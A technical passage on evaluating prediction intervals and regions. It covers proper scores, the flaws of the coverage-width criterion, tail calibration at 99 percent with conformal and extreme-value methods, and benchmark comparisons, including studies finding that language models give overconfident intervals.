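The interval score is proper for intervals with equal tails, so a forecaster can score better on average with one of these than with a shorter interval that has the same coverage. Suppose a waiting time has an exponential distribution with a mean of one day. The equal-tailed 90 percent interval runs from 0.05 to 3.00 days, and the shortest 90 percent interval runs from 0 to 2.30 days. The shortest interval is 22 percent narrower, but its average interval score is 4.30, which is worse than the 3.97 for the equal-tailed interval.

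Could another score single out the shortest interval? Brehmer and Gneiting show that for many kinds of distribution it is impossible. One of their examples, with α = 0.1, uses two distributions:

- P puts 90 percent of the probability evenly between 0 and 1, and the rest evenly between 2 and 5. Its shortest 90 percent interval is 0 to 1.
- Q puts 90 percent evenly between 0 and 2, and the rest evenly between 2 and 5. Its shortest 90 percent interval is 0 to 2.

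In any mixture of P and Q, however small the share of Q, the interval from 0 to 1 holds less than 90 percent, so the shortest interval that holds 90 percent is 0 to 2. Suppose some score always gave the shortest such interval the lowest average. Then 0 to 1 would have the lower average score under P, and 0 to 2 would under Q. The average score under a mixture is the same mixture of the two averages, so as the share of Q grows, the difference between the intervals' average scores changes steadily from one sign to the other. At some share the two averages are equal, even though 0 to 2 is the correct answer there, so the score fails to single it out.

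Brehmer and Gneiting extend the impossibility result to broader classes of distributions, but their proof needs distributions with a stretch of zero probability next to the shortest interval. It is still unknown whether a suitable score exists when the density is positive everywhere, as with mixtures of normal distributions. Fissler, Frongillo and colleagues (2020), in *Forecast Evaluation of Quantiles, Prediction Intervals, and other Set-Valued Functionals*, reached the impossibility result independently. They found that it holds whether the forecaster has to name one shortest interval or all of them, and that a similar argument rules out a score for the region of smallest area.

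The area-rank score favors the shortest interval in the waiting-time example. A forecaster who draws intervals starting at 0 scores 3.30, and one who draws equal-tailed intervals scores 3.97. This does not contradict the impossibility, which concerns scores computed from one interval and the outcome. The area-rank score also uses the larger regions that the forecaster would have drawn at higher levels, so it cannot be computed for a forecaster who reports only one region.

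The problem also becomes solvable if the size is fixed and forecasts are compared on coverage. Brehmer and Gneiting consider the modal interval, which has a fixed length and the highest possible coverage. Counting how often the interval contains the outcome is a proper score for it, and essentially the only one. The equivalent for regions is to give every forecaster the same area. With 14.5 units each, the informed and overconfident forecasters draw the same circles, which contain 90 percent of storms, while the uninformed forecaster's regions contain 21 percent.

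Another solution is to fix the midpoint of the interval, for example at the mean of the distribution. *Backtesting Systemic Risk Forecasts using Multi-Objective Elicitability* (2021) constructs a two-part score for this case. The first part scores the midpoint. The second scores the length, but is used only to compare forecasters who tie on the first.

### The coverage–width criterion

Many engineering papers have used a score that is not proper at all. Khosravi, Nahavandi and Creighton (2009), in *Integrating simulated annealing and delta technique for constructing optimal prediction intervals*, proposed a criterion that combines the length and coverage of intervals, and tuned a neural network's intervals to minimise it. Khosravi, Nahavandi and colleagues (2011), in *Lower upper bound estimation method for construction of neural network-based prediction intervals*, introduced a method that,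 according to *Large width penalization for neural network-based prediction interval estimation* (2024), trains a network on the coverage–width criterion directly. Pinson and Tastu give the criterion's formula:

average width, if the coverage reaches the nominal level;
average width × (1 + exp(η × shortfall)), if it does not.

The shortfall is the nominal level minus the empirical coverage, and η is any positive number the user chooses. Because the formula multiplies by the width, an interval of zero width gets the best possible score, zero, even if it misses every time. This remains true with η = 50, which makes the factor in brackets about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ when coverage is zero.

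An optimiser is unlikely to find this solution, since a width of 10⁻¹⁰ would still score in the billions. Pinson and Tastu found a trick that doesn't need such a small average width. Their outcomes lie between 0 and 1 and cluster near both ends, with density 12(x − ½)². The correct 90 percent interval with equal tails runs from 0.017 to 0.983, so it scores 0.966. A rival forecast gives the whole range from 0 to 1 in nine cases out of ten, chosen at random, and the single point 0.5 in the tenth. It covers 90 percent of outcomes with an average width of 0.9, so it scores better.

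The interval score ranks them correctly, with 0.98 for the correct interval and 1.65 for the random one. The single point at 0.5 is expensive, because it misses by 0.375 on average and each such miss costs 7.5. (A region that may come in two pieces does better than either. Leaving out the middle, where outcomes are rare, gives 90 percent coverage with a total length of 0.54 and an area-rank score of 0.65.)

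The criterion also jumps when coverage falls below the nominal level. With η = 50 and 1,000 test cases, a method with 900 hits gets a score equal to its average width, but with 899 hits its score would be more than twice that. A perfectly calibrated 90 percent method would get fewer than 900 hits in nearly half of such test sets, so chance alone could double its score.

Khosravi and Nahavandi (2014) replied in *Closure to the Discussion of "Prediction Intervals for Short-Term Wind Farm Generation Forecasts"*. Kabir, Khosravi and colleagues (2019) later wrote in *Optimal Uncertainty-guided Neural Network Training* that training with the available cost functions did not always converge, or produce optimal intervals when it did. Comparisons based only on the criterion are therefore weak evidence about which intervals are better, but readers can still use the coverage and width if a paper reports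 them separately.

### Width against distance missed

A proper score at one level says nothing about the others. The interval-score ROC curve of Milanesi and colleagues, with average width on the horizontal axis and average distance missed on the vertical one, shows all levels at once. It takes its name from the curves that plot a classifier's true positives against its false positives. For the temperature forecaster, some points on the curve are:

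| Nominal level | Average width | Average distance missed | Slope of the curve | Interval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.70 | 0.597 | −0.25 | 5.08 |
| 80% | 5.13 | 0.189 | −0.10 | 7.02 |
| 90% | 6.58 | 0.084 | −0.05 | 8.25 |
| 99% | 10.30 | 0.006 | −0.005 | 11.57 |

The interval score at a given α is the width plus 2/α times the distance missed. On a graph of distance missed against width, all points with the same score therefore lie on a straight line with slope −α/2, which meets the horizontal axis at the score itself. A forecaster's best interval for α = 0.1 is at the point where a line with slope −0.05, moved towards the origin, only just touches the forecaster's curve.

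Miscalibration shows in the slope of the curve of average distance missed against interval width. Widening an interval slightly, by equal amounts at both ends, reduces the average distance missed by half the added width times the miss rate, so the slope is minus half the miss rate. The Laplace forecaster of Milanesi and colleagues has nominal 90 percent intervals that cover 97.9 percent, which gives a slope of about −0.011. Moving along the curve to a slope of −0.05, which corresponds to a 10 percent miss rate, corrects the intervals.

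Milanesi and colleagues prove that the curve of the true distribution is convex and that no other forecaster's curve can fall below it. An imperfect forecaster's curve can be non-convex, and two forecasters' curves can cross. In one of their simulations, half of the outcomes come from a Laplace distribution centred at 0.3 and half from a wider normal distribution centred at −0.3. A forecaster who always uses the Laplace distribution does better with narrow intervals, and one who always uses the normal distribution does better with wide ones. Scoring them only at 50 percent would therefore give a different ranking from scoring them only at 99 percent, and the graph shows where the ranking changes.

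They combine such forecasters by drawing the highest convex curve that never rises above either of theirs and using, at each α, whichever forecaster's curve touches it. The combined intervals may no longer be nested, so part of the 80 percent interval could lie outside the 90 percent one unless the user adds a correction. As with any choice between methods, the choice of forecaster at each α needs data other than the test cases, because the combined curve can never look worse than its parts on the data used to build it.

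The curve uses distance in one dimension. For regions, the same graph can plot average area on the horizontal axis and the average of max(0, a(y) − A) on the vertical axis. Lines of equal area-rank score then have slope −α.

### One number or two side by side

Milanesi and colleagues object that a single score hides the trade-off between narrow intervals and accurate ones. The area-rank score of the informed forecaster's circles shows how much it can hide. Here the circles always have the right centre and only their size changes, while the score stays at the 90 percent level:

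| Coverage | Area | Area-rank score |
|---|---|---|
| 68.4% | 7.2 | 27.1 |
| 80% | 10.1 | 22.7 |
| 87% | 12.8 | 21.0 |
| 90% | 14.5 | 20.8 |
| 95% | 18.8 | 22.0 |
| 98.4% | 26.1 | 27.1 |

The first and last circles have the same score, although one misses 32 percent of storms and the other 1.6 percent. A user can tell from coverage and area whether to enlarge the region or shrink it, but not from the score alone.

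A score is useful for comparing regions whose coverages differ slightly. In the table, going from 90 to 87 percent coverage reduces the area by 11 percent but worsens the score by only 1.1 percent. So small errors in size hardly affect the ranking, which depends mostly on how well the regions are placed and shaped.

The same tolerance is a drawback for anyone who has promised 90 percent coverage. Suppose a rival's regions are 2 percent smaller than the informed forecaster's at equal coverage, but are issued at a size that covers only 87 percent. The rival scores 20.6, better than the informed forecaster's 20.8, so a ranking by score would put the rival first even though it misses 13 percent of storms instead of 10. As with raw areas, that ranking helps only users who can resize the regions.

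Hallberg Szabadváry and Löfström defend scores for data that are not exchangeable. There nobody can assume that a method has the right coverage, so they prefer the interval score to size alone. They still report the error rate and the width next to it. In one experiment they predicted the quality of 6,397 wines with 90 percent intervals, adjusting the level after every hit or miss. They compared a conformal method with ordinary least-squares intervals, which are cheaper to compute:

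| Method | Miss rate | Average width | Interval score | Infinite intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal | 9.94% | 2.401 | 3.244 | 0.08% |
| Least squares | 9.91% | 2.401 | 3.235 | 0.22% |

Least squares has the slightly better average interval score, but the averages leave out infinite intervals. Least squares produced 14 of these and the conformal method produced 5. If nine of the infinite intervals from least squares had been finite, with scores of about 9.4 each, the two averages would be equal. Hallberg Szabadváry and Löfström conclude that it is not obvious which method is better.

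Coverage can be less reliable than a proper score when the outcomes are counts. Brehmer and Gneiting point out that even a perfect forecaster's intervals may then have to cover more than the nominal level, because the probability is concentrated on whole numbers. Given enough data, a test of coverage against the nominal level will reject that forecaster, while a comparison by a proper score remains valid.

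A user may care about more than coverage and area, whether they are reported separately or combined in a score. Yang and colleagues also report the number of convex pieces that make up the region. A region in twenty pieces may be smaller than an ellipse but harder to use, for example when a planner has to find the worst case inside it.

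## What changes between 90 and 99 percent

Of 1,000 past errors, about the 100 largest lie outside a 90 percent region, and only about the ten largest lie outside a 99 percent region. The 90 percent region depends mostly on the bulk of the errors, which most reasonable models describe similarly. The 99 percent region depends on the tail, the few largest errors, where models can differ widely and there is little data to choose between them.

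### A Gaussian forecast of heavy-tailed errors

Suppose the forecast errors follow the bivariate Student t distribution with 4 degrees of freedom from the earlier examples, with no correlation and scale 1 in each direction. If R is the distance between the forecast and the outcome, then

P(R² > c) = (1 + c/4)^(−2).

The density falls with distance, so the smallest region at any confidence level is a circle, with area πc. This is the oracle region, which a forecaster who knew the true distribution would draw. For a miss rate of 10 percent, c = 4(√10 − 1) = 8.65 and the area is 27.2. For 1 percent, c = 4(10 − 1) = 36 and the area is 113.1.

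A rival centres the circles correctly but fits a Gaussian distribution with the same covariance. Each coordinate of the error has variance 4/(4 − 2) = 2, so under the Gaussian R² exceeds c with probability exp(−c/4). The rival's 90 percent circle has c = 4 ln 10 = 9.21 and area 28.9, and its 99 percent circle has c = 4 ln 100 = 18.42 and area 57.9. Putting these values into the true formula gives real miss rates of 3.303^(−2), or 9.2 percent, and 5.605^(−2), or 3.2 percent.

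The area-rank score also depends on the average excess of the area rank over the circle's area, which is 4π/(1 + c/4) for a circle with threshold c. At the 99 percent level, the oracle's score is 113.1 + 100 × 4π/10 = 238.8, and the Gaussian forecaster's is 57.9 + 100 × 4π/5.605 = 282.1.

| Nominal level | Gaussian coverage | Gaussian area | Oracle area | Gaussian score | Oracle score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
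| 50% | 65.1% | 8.7 | 5.2 | 23.6 | 23.0 |
| 80% | 85.3% | 20.2 | 15.5 | 44.3 | 43.6 |
| 90% | 90.8% | 28.9 | 27.2 | 67.0 | 66.9 |
| 95% | 93.7% | 37.6 | 43.6 | 100.5 | 99.8 |
| 99% | 96.8% | 57.9 | 113.1 | 282.1 | 238.8 |
| 99.9% | 98.4% | 86.8 | 384.8 | 1,676 | 782 |

The Gaussian forecaster looks fine at 90 percent confidence. A test on 1,000 storms could not distinguish its 90.8 percent coverage from 90, and the scores differ by about 0.1 percent. At 99 percent confidence, the same forecaster misses more than three times as often as the intended 1 percent, and its circle is half the size it should be.

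The agreement at 90 percent is partly luck. The largest 1 percent of these errors contribute 19 percent of the variance, against 6 percent for Gaussian errors. These large errors inflate the fitted covariance, so the Gaussian circles are too large for most of the errors but still too small for the tail. The two effects cancel at a nominal level of about 92 percent, close to the level most evaluators test.

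Conformal calibration can correct both this forecaster and the overconfident one, but the correction varies much more between calibration sets at 99 percent, even with far more than the minimum of 99 calibration cases. With 1,000 cases, nine calibration sets in ten would give the 90 percent circle an area between 24 and 31, and the 99 percent circle an area between 88 and 158.

### Reaching outliers with a fixed shape

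Calibration does not change a region's shape, and a bad shape can add far more area at 99 percent than at 90. Suppose 97 percent of errors scatter around the forecast with variance 1 in each direction, and the other 3 percent, perhaps from storms caught in a strong current, scatter the same way around a point ten units to the east.

| Region | Area at 90% | Area at 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Circle around the forecast | 16.5 | 345 |
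| Ellipse with the shape of the errors' covariance | about 22 | about 170 |
| Highest-density region | 16.5 | 44 |

At 90 percent, the best region is a circle of radius 2.3, which doesn't need to cover the outliers. At 99 percent, the region has to contain two-thirds of them. A circle around the forecast needs a radius of 10.5 to do that, so it extends just as far west, north and south, where almost no storms go. The ellipse is longer from east to west, but it also has to grow in every direction. Meyer and Xu give the same explanation for why ellipsoids expand into low-density areas.

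The highest-density region instead adds a separate circle of radius 1.9 around the outliers and enlarges the main circle to radius 3.2. A forecaster can draw the second circle only after learning where the outliers fall, and 1,000 past errors would contain about 30 of them. Flexible shapes can therefore help most at 99 percent, where there is the least data for fitting them.

### How few misses decide a score

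In the Student t example, 125.7 of the oracle's 238.8 points at 99 percent come from misses. In a test on 1,000 storms, about ten misses would therefore produce more than half of the score.

A single storm can change the average score by more than the 43-point gap between the two forecasters. The worst of 1,000 storms typically has an area rank of about 465. Its excess over the oracle's circle is about 350, which adds 35 points to the average score after multiplying by 100 and dividing by the 1,000 storms. In one test set out of 20, the worst storm adds more than 160 points. The score's variance is infinite under this distribution, so a standard error computed from the sample would also tend to understate the noise.

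Comparing the forecasters storm by storm removes most of this noise. Their circles have the same centre, so a storm outside both circles adds the same amount to the difference between the forecasters, however far away it lands. The difference averages 43 per storm, with a standard deviation of about 656, so an evaluator would need about 1,800 independent storms to detect it with 80 percent power. The comparison does not have this advantage when the regions have different centres, because an extreme storm can be much farther from one centre than from the other.

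Some evaluators cap the score so that one very large miss cannot dominate the average. *CausalDS* (2026), a benchmark that tests AI agents on causal data analysis, scales each interval score to the size of the quantity and caps it at 10. For its 95 percent intervals for causal effects, a miss by the full size of the effect brings the score to the cap if the effect is at least one-third.

A cap also weakens the incentive to report honest intervals, because the penalty stops growing once a miss reaches the cap. If most misses reach it, the score applies a nearly fixed penalty per miss, much like the excess-mass score, and the interval with the best average score may not have the nominal coverage. Reporting the uncapped score as well, with the share of it that comes from the worst few cases, would show readers how much the cap matters.

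### Language models asked for 99 percent intervals

A forecaster that states no explicit distribution, such as a language model, can still fail in the tail. *LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) introduced FermiEval, a benchmark of estimation questions from the Science Olympiad, a school competition. One question asks how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania, and the answer is about 10¹³. For each question, the model gives an interval at a stated confidence level, with whole powers of ten as its ends. The answers are fixed facts rather than future outcomes, but coverage and interval scores work the same way.

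Nominal 99 percent intervals contained the answer only 65 percent of the time on average, so they missed about 35 times as often as they should have. Asking for more confidence hardly changed the result. The table gives coverage for GPT-4o-mini and interval scores averaged over GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and a Grok model, on 500 test questions.

| Nominal level | GPT-4o-mini coverage | Average score as given | Average score after conformal adjustment | Reduction |
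|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63% | 29.3 | 21.9 | 25% |
| 95% | 59% | 59.5 | 43.0 | 28% |
| 99% | 64% | 292.7 | 118.8 | 59% |

The models barely widened their intervals as the confidence level rose. The multiplier on the distance missed rises from 20 to 40 to 200 across the three levels, and the scores before adjustment rise almost exactly in proportion. Misses must therefore account for nearly all of the score, and the average distance missed must have stayed about the same.

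The conformal adjustment restored coverage to about 99 percent. Epstein and colleagues report that it cut the interval score by 54 percent, which matches the result for GPT-4o-mini; the average over the three models is 59 percent. The method measures how far each calibration answer fell outside its interval and moves both ends of every new interval by a high quantile of those distances. With 500 calibration questions, the 99 percent correction is the fifth-largest distance, so five bad answers can determine the correction to every interval.

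Even with coverage restored, the intervals may give a reader little information about any particular question. If the score counts powers of ten, as the format of the questions suggests, the sum of width and penalties still averages about 119. The vast majority of the answers lie between 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁴⁰, a span of 60 powers of ten.

Epstein and colleagues explain the flat coverage with a "perception tunnel" theory, in which a model treats a random slice of its belief distribution as the whole each time it answers. If the slice holds 65 percent of the probability, a 99 percent interval covers about 64 percent, however carefully the model computes it. They prove that if the theory holds, one can recover the right interval by asking the same question many times. For a 99 percent interval, one takes the 0.5 percent quantile of the lower ends and the 99.5 percent quantile of the upper ends, which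 would require hundreds of answers per question. Their results fit the theory, but they would also fit a model that gives much the same interval whatever level the question states.

Building GPT-4o-mini's intervals from the probabilities it assigns to possible answers raised coverage from 64 to 90 percent at the 99 percent level and improved the score from 238 to 191. At the 90 percent level, the same method raised coverage from 63 to 85 percent but worsened the score from 27.9 to 33.3, because the gain in coverage did not make up for the wider intervals.

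Newer models do better but remain overconfident. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked 11 models for 90 percent intervals on 1,000 forecasting questions, such as the size of the 2025 silver deficit. The models could search a collection of news articles. None reached 90 percent coverage. The best were Gemini 3.1 Pro at 79.1 percent, Grok 4 at 76.4 and GPT-5.4 at 75.3, and the worst was DeepSeek v3.2 at 61.5.

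In a separate test at 80, 90 and 95 percent, GPT-5.1, Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro widened their intervals as the level rose, but not by enough, and the gap between nominal and actual coverage grew. GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.5 had better interval scores at higher levels. A fixed interval cannot score better at 95 percent than at 90, because the penalty for misses is larger. So on average, the 95 percent intervals from GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.5 would have scored better at 90 percent than the 90 percent intervals they gave.

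*CausalDS* tested newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Every model's nominal 95 percent intervals covered the true value less than 95 percent of the time on both exams, but each run had only seven interval tasks on one exam and 34 on the other. A perfectly calibrated model would cover all seven about 70 percent of the time, so the smaller exam gives little evidence of how far any one model falls short. Neither benchmark tests the 99 percent level.

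### Using the observed tail better

Some remedies for scarce tail data only use the existing errors more carefully. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) changes the quantile level so that the guarantee remains informative when the calibration set is small.

*Conformal Prediction Intervals with Tail-Specific Guarantees* (2026) calibrates the lower and upper ends of an interval separately. In simulations with skewed and heavy-tailed errors, this made the miss rate on each side much more accurate. However, its guarantee on overall coverage is looser than that of ordinary two-sided calibration, and it needs more data. A 99 percent interval that allows a 0.5 percent miss rate on each side needs at least 199 calibration cases for both ends to be finite, compared with 99 with ordinary calibration.

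An interval's two ends need not have equal miss rates. *Asymptotic length of conformal prediction intervals under different tail allocations* (2026) studies how the split affects length. One of its options gives the lower end the smallest miss rate that still yields a finite bound and gives the upper end the rest. In the earlier example of a waiting time with a mean of one day, 1,000 calibration cases would allow a miss rate of 0.1 percent at the lower end and 0.9 percent at the upper end. The 99 percent interval is then 4.71 days long, 11 percent shorter than the one with equal tails. The coverage guarantee holds only if the forecaster chooses the split without looking at the calibration cases.

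### Extrapolating the tail

All these methods take their bounds from observed errors. If the confidence level is too high for the number of calibration cases, conformal regions become infinite. *Extreme Conformal Prediction* (Pasche, Lam and Engelke, 2025) replaces the missing observations with a fitted curve from extreme value theory, the statistics of rare, large events.

The curve is the generalized Pareto distribution. For many distributions, the part above a high threshold u has approximately this form:

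P(S > u + x) ≈ P(S > u) × (1 + ξx/σ)^(−1/ξ),

where S is the error, σ sets the scale and ξ sets how heavy the tail is. A positive ξ means a heavy tail, ξ = 0 means an exponential one, and a negative ξ means that errors have an upper limit. The method has four steps:

1. Choose a threshold, such as the 95 percent quantile of the calibration errors.
2. Fit ξ and σ to the errors above it.
3. Compute the quantile for the required miss rate α, which is u + (σ/ξ) × [(0.05/α)^ξ − 1].
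4. Use the upper end of a confidence interval for a high quantile instead of the estimate itself.

The Student t example fits this curve exactly, with ξ = 1/2 for R². The Gaussian forecaster in effect assumes ξ = 0. At the 95 percent threshold, u is 13.9 and σ is 8.94, so the 99 percent quantile is 13.9 + 17.9 × (√5 − 1) = 36, as before. Replacing √5 with √50 gives the 99.9 percent quantile.

The forecaster has to estimate ξ from few errors. With 1,000 calibration cases, only 50 lie above the threshold, and the standard error of ξ is about 0.21. If the estimate is one standard error too low or too high and everything else is correct, the 99 percent area is 101 or 128 instead of 113, and the 99.9 percent area is 248 or 640 instead of 385.

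Extrapolation helps little at confidence levels that the data reach. By the usual large-sample formulas, the 99 percent area has a standard deviation of about 17 with the fitted tail and about 20 with the ordinary conformal method, even though the assumed curve is exactly right in this example. Extrapolation is most useful with small calibration sets or at levels beyond 99 percent.

The fourth step protects against such errors. If the upper end of the interval exceeds the true 99.5 percent quantile with probability at least 99.5 percent, a new error stays below that end with probability at least 0.995 × 0.995, or 99 percent. In simulations with 1,000 to 10,000 calibration cases and allowed miss rates from 0.1 down to 0.001 percent, the simple estimate often covered too little. Confidence intervals based on the profile likelihood, the most cautious variant, nearly always reached the target,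 but they often covered more than necessary, especially with Gaussian errors. Their calculation also failed in up to 85 percent of runs with the smallest calibration set and lowest miss rate.

This method gives up the finite-sample guarantee. Besides exchangeable data, it needs a tail that follows the curve above the chosen threshold. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin, 2026) explains that flexible models behave arbitrarily where data are missing, so any guarantee there requires further assumptions. A high threshold leaves few errors for the fit, while a low one includes errors from the bulk that do not follow the curve.

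The example with outliers to the east violates the assumption that distances above the 95 percent threshold follow a heavy-tailed generalized Pareto distribution. The density of that distribution falls steadily from the threshold outwards, but the distances in the example form one group near 3 and another near 10.

In two dimensions, the method can set the size of a region but not its shape, because it uses only one number per error. Engelke and colleagues note that no simple family of curves describes every joint tail. Methods for several dimensions shrink a rare set towards the centre, where there are more data, then estimate the probability of the shrunken set and rescale it. A forecaster who enlarges a 95 percent region to get a 99.9 percent one similarly assumes that the tail keeps its shape farther out.

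Pasche and colleagues also tested their method on one-day-ahead forecasts of the river Aare in Bern. They calibrated on ten years of daily data and tested on the next 38 years. Because the river's flow varies with the season, they gave more weight to calibration days from the same time of year as the forecast. The ordinary conformal method covered too few outcomes at fairly high confidence levels and gave infinite intervals at the two highest, while theirs gave finite intervals that met the coverage target for every forecasting model.

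At their highest level, 99.99 percent, a calibrated method should miss 1.4 times on average in those 38 years. If misses were independent, a method that missed twice as often would still have nearly a one-in-four chance of missing at most once. Even 38 years of daily data are therefore weak evidence that the intervals have the right coverage at that level.

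## What comparisons found on simulated and real data

Published comparisons use both simulated and real data. Evaluators who simulate the outcomes know their true distribution, so they can compute the oracle region and generate as many test cases as they like. But a simulation contains only the difficulties its author thought of. Real data contain unplanned outliers and odd shapes, but evaluators don't know how small a region could have been, so they can only compare the methods with each other. Real data also change over time, but most comparisons split the cases at random, which hides this.

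### A simulation with a known smallest region

Meyer and Xu simulated 10,000 cases with one input, x, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and two outputs that follow wavy curves in x, with noise added. The first coordinate of the noise, z₁, is normal with standard deviation 0.3. The second is z₂ + 0.5z₁² minus a constant, where z₂ is normal with standard deviation 0.1. A perfect model's errors would therefore form a shallow arc.

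They fitted a linear regression and a small neural network on half of the cases, calibrated on a quarter and tested on the rest, with 30 random seeds. They compared five regions, each with one fixed shape that moves with the prediction:

- The rectangle gives each output's interval half the allowed miss rate.
- The ellipse takes its shape from the covariance of past errors.
- The density region contains the points that have many past errors nearby.
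- The optimal transport region comes from a map that rearranges the errors into a standard round distribution with as little movement as possible. It ranks errors by their distance from the centre after the move.
- The kernel region, which is Meyer and Xu's own proposal, starts from the density region and corrects for direction.

The kernel region gives an error e the score

score(e) = 1 + c − 2p(e) − Σⱼ λⱼ/(λⱼ + γ) × βⱼ(e)²,

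where p(e) is the average similarity between e and the past errors, and c is a constant. Similarity falls from 1 towards 0 as the distance between two errors grows. The sum runs over the main directions in which past errors vary, after a transformation that the similarity measure defines. In direction j, λⱼ is the amount of variation and βⱼ(e) is how far e lies along it. Subtracting the sum makes the score more lenient in directions where large errors are common.

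Two of the competing methods are special cases of the score. If γ is very large, the sum vanishes and the score gives the density region. Replacing the similarity measure with an ordinary product of coordinates gives the ellipse.

Meyer and Xu's results do not include the oracle region, but its area is easy to compute. Adding 0.5z₁² slides each thin vertical strip of the plane up without stretching it, so the bend leaves areas unchanged. The oracle region is a bent ellipse with the same area as the unbent one, which is −2π ln α × 0.3 × 0.1. With the neural network, the average areas were:

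| Region | 90% | 95% | 98% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 0.434 | 0.565 | 0.737 | 0.868 |
| Kernel | 0.478 | 0.643 | 0.855 | 1.042 |
| Optimal transport | 0.524 | 0.723 | 0.993 | 1.251 |
| Ellipse | 0.527 | 0.756 | 1.155 | 1.560 |
| Rectangle | 0.529 | 0.721 | 1.004 | 1.289 |
| Density | 0.566 | 0.780 | 1.050 | 1.300 |

At 90 percent, the ellipse is 21 percent larger than the oracle region and about the same size as the rectangle and the optimal transport region. At 99 percent, it is 80 percent larger than the oracle and the largest of the regions compared, because it has to grow in every direction to reach errors at the two ends of the arc. The kernel region stays closest to the oracle, but its excess doubles from 10 to 20 percent. Some of this excess comes from the network's mistakes about the curves, which no choice of shape can remove.

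With the linear regression, the ellipse's fall is just as clear:

| Region | 90% | 95% | 98% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel | 2.50 | 3.06 | 3.84 | 4.42 |
| Ellipse | 2.83 | 3.57 | 4.95 | 6.30 |
| Optimal transport | 2.95 | 3.61 | 4.39 | 5.05 |
| Density | 3.15 | 3.88 | 4.70 | 5.30 |
| Rectangle | 4.09 | 4.97 | 6.00 | 6.72 |

The ellipse ranks second at 90 and 95 percent confidence and fourth at 98 and 99. Someone who compared the methods only at 90 percent would choose it over optimal transport, but at 99 percent its area is 25 percent larger than optimal transport's.

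The choice of prediction model affects the area far more here than the choice of shape. At 90 percent, the largest region around the neural network's predictions has less than a quarter of the area of the smallest region around the linear model's predictions. A straight line cannot follow the waves, so the linear model's errors include the parts of the curves that it missed. None of the five shapes depends on x, so they all have to allow for these errors at every x.

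Differences in coverage do not explain the differences in area, because every method's average coverage was within 0.3 percentage points of the nominal level. At 90 percent confidence, coverage varied between seeds with a standard deviation of 1.0 to 1.3 points. The theoretical standard deviation for a conformal method is 1.04 points with 1,250 cases to set the threshold and 2,500 test cases, so the code seems to work as it should.

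### The same methods on houses, proteins and blogs

Meyer and Xu also tested the methods on 50 random splits of three real datasets. House contains home sales in King County, Washington; Bio contains properties of proteins; and Blog contains feedback on blog posts. All three originally had a single output, so the study followed earlier work and turned other columns into outputs. In the two-output version of House, for example, the task is to predict a sale's price and latitude. The data are real, but few users would need to make these particular predictions.

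The table shows the kernel region's area divided by the ellipse's area for a linear model with two outputs. The simulated row is the ratio of average areas, while the other rows average the ratio over splits.

| Data | 90% | 95% | 98% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| House | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| Bio | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| Blog | 0.46 | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.62 |

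Meyer and Xu report that the kernel region's gains are largest with many outputs and at high confidence levels. This describes the simulation well. On real data, the kernel region saves more area at 99 percent than at 90 in nine of the 12 combinations of dataset and number of outputs. With two outputs, this holds for House but not for Bio or Blog. With more outputs, the only exception is Bio with three.

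The saving also does not grow steadily with the confidence level. It shrinks between 90 and 95 percent in nine of the 12 combinations, and in most of those it recovers only at 98 or 99 percent, so two levels are too few to establish a trend.

The areas may explain why Bio and Blog differ from the simulation. The next table shows how many times larger each region is at 99 percent than at 90, again with the linear model and two outputs. For normal errors, the factor would be exactly 2.

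| Data | Kernel | Ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| House | 2.9 | 3.7 |
| Bio | 4.1 | 3.0 |
| Blog | 8.9 | 6.6 |

All three real datasets have much heavier tails than the simulation. On Bio and Blog, the kernel region is very small at 90 percent, probably because it closely follows a dense core of errors, while the ellipse extends past it. At 99 percent, the kernel region has to surround scattered large errors, with few past errors to show where they fall. The ellipse fits only roughly at both levels, so it loses less in moving to 99 percent. This is only one possible explanation, and testing it would take a simulation with a dense core and a heavy tail.

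The other methods also ranked differently on simulated and real data. In the simulation with the neural network, the rectangle was smaller than the ellipse at 95 percent and above. On the real datasets, the rectangle was the largest region throughout. The simulation's noise is uncorrelated between its two coordinates, so a rectangle includes little unnecessary area there, whereas many real outputs are correlated.

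The kernel region did best overall. With linear predictions, it was the smallest in every combination of dataset, number of outputs and level. With the neural network, it was the smallest in 41 of 48 combinations. All seven exceptions were at 98 or 99 percent, and six were on Blog, where the density region was up to 12 percent smaller. With two outputs on Blog, the kernel region's average area was 1.72 at 90 percent, against 1.78 for the density region, but 20.2 against 18.5 at 99 percent. The two methods differ only in the correction for direction, so the correction helped in the bulk of the errors but did some harm in the tail.

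Better predictions also reduced the area less at 99 percent confidence than at 90 percent. With two outputs and kernel regions, replacing the linear model with the neural network reduced the area at 90 percent by 27 percent on House, 23 percent on Bio and 44 percent on Blog. At 99 percent, the reductions were 8, 5 and 26 percent. The network made typical errors much smaller but reduced the largest errors less. A developer who measures a new model's benefit at 90 percent would overestimate the benefit for users of 99 percent regions.

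Meyer and Xu's summary also says that gains grow with the number of outputs, but this pattern is weaker when measured per axis. On House at 99 percent, the kernel-to-ellipsoid ratio per axis is 0.74 with four outputs, 0.72 with six and with eight, and 0.78 with ten, so the gain stops growing after about six outputs. The sets of outputs also include different columns, so the number of outputs is not the only thing that changes.

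On the House data with six, eight and ten outputs, the ellipsoid was smaller than the density region at 90 percent and larger at 99, with both prediction models. With ten outputs and the linear model, the density region had 2.6 times the ellipsoid's volume at 90 percent and 0.67 times at 99. In the simulation, when the predictions were linear, the ellipse was also smaller than the density region at 90 percent but not at 99.

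### How much depends on the settings

The kernel score has two settings, γ and a length scale that determines how quickly similarity falls with distance. Meyer and Xu set both by simple rules instead of tuning them for each dataset. The length scale is half the median distance between past errors.

They also tried nine length scales, the widest 256 times the narrowest, with seven values of γ. On House with four outputs at 90 percent, the default settings gave regions with about half the ellipsoid's volume, and many nearby settings did about equally well. A very wide length scale with a very small γ gave regions with 4.1 times the ellipsoid's volume.

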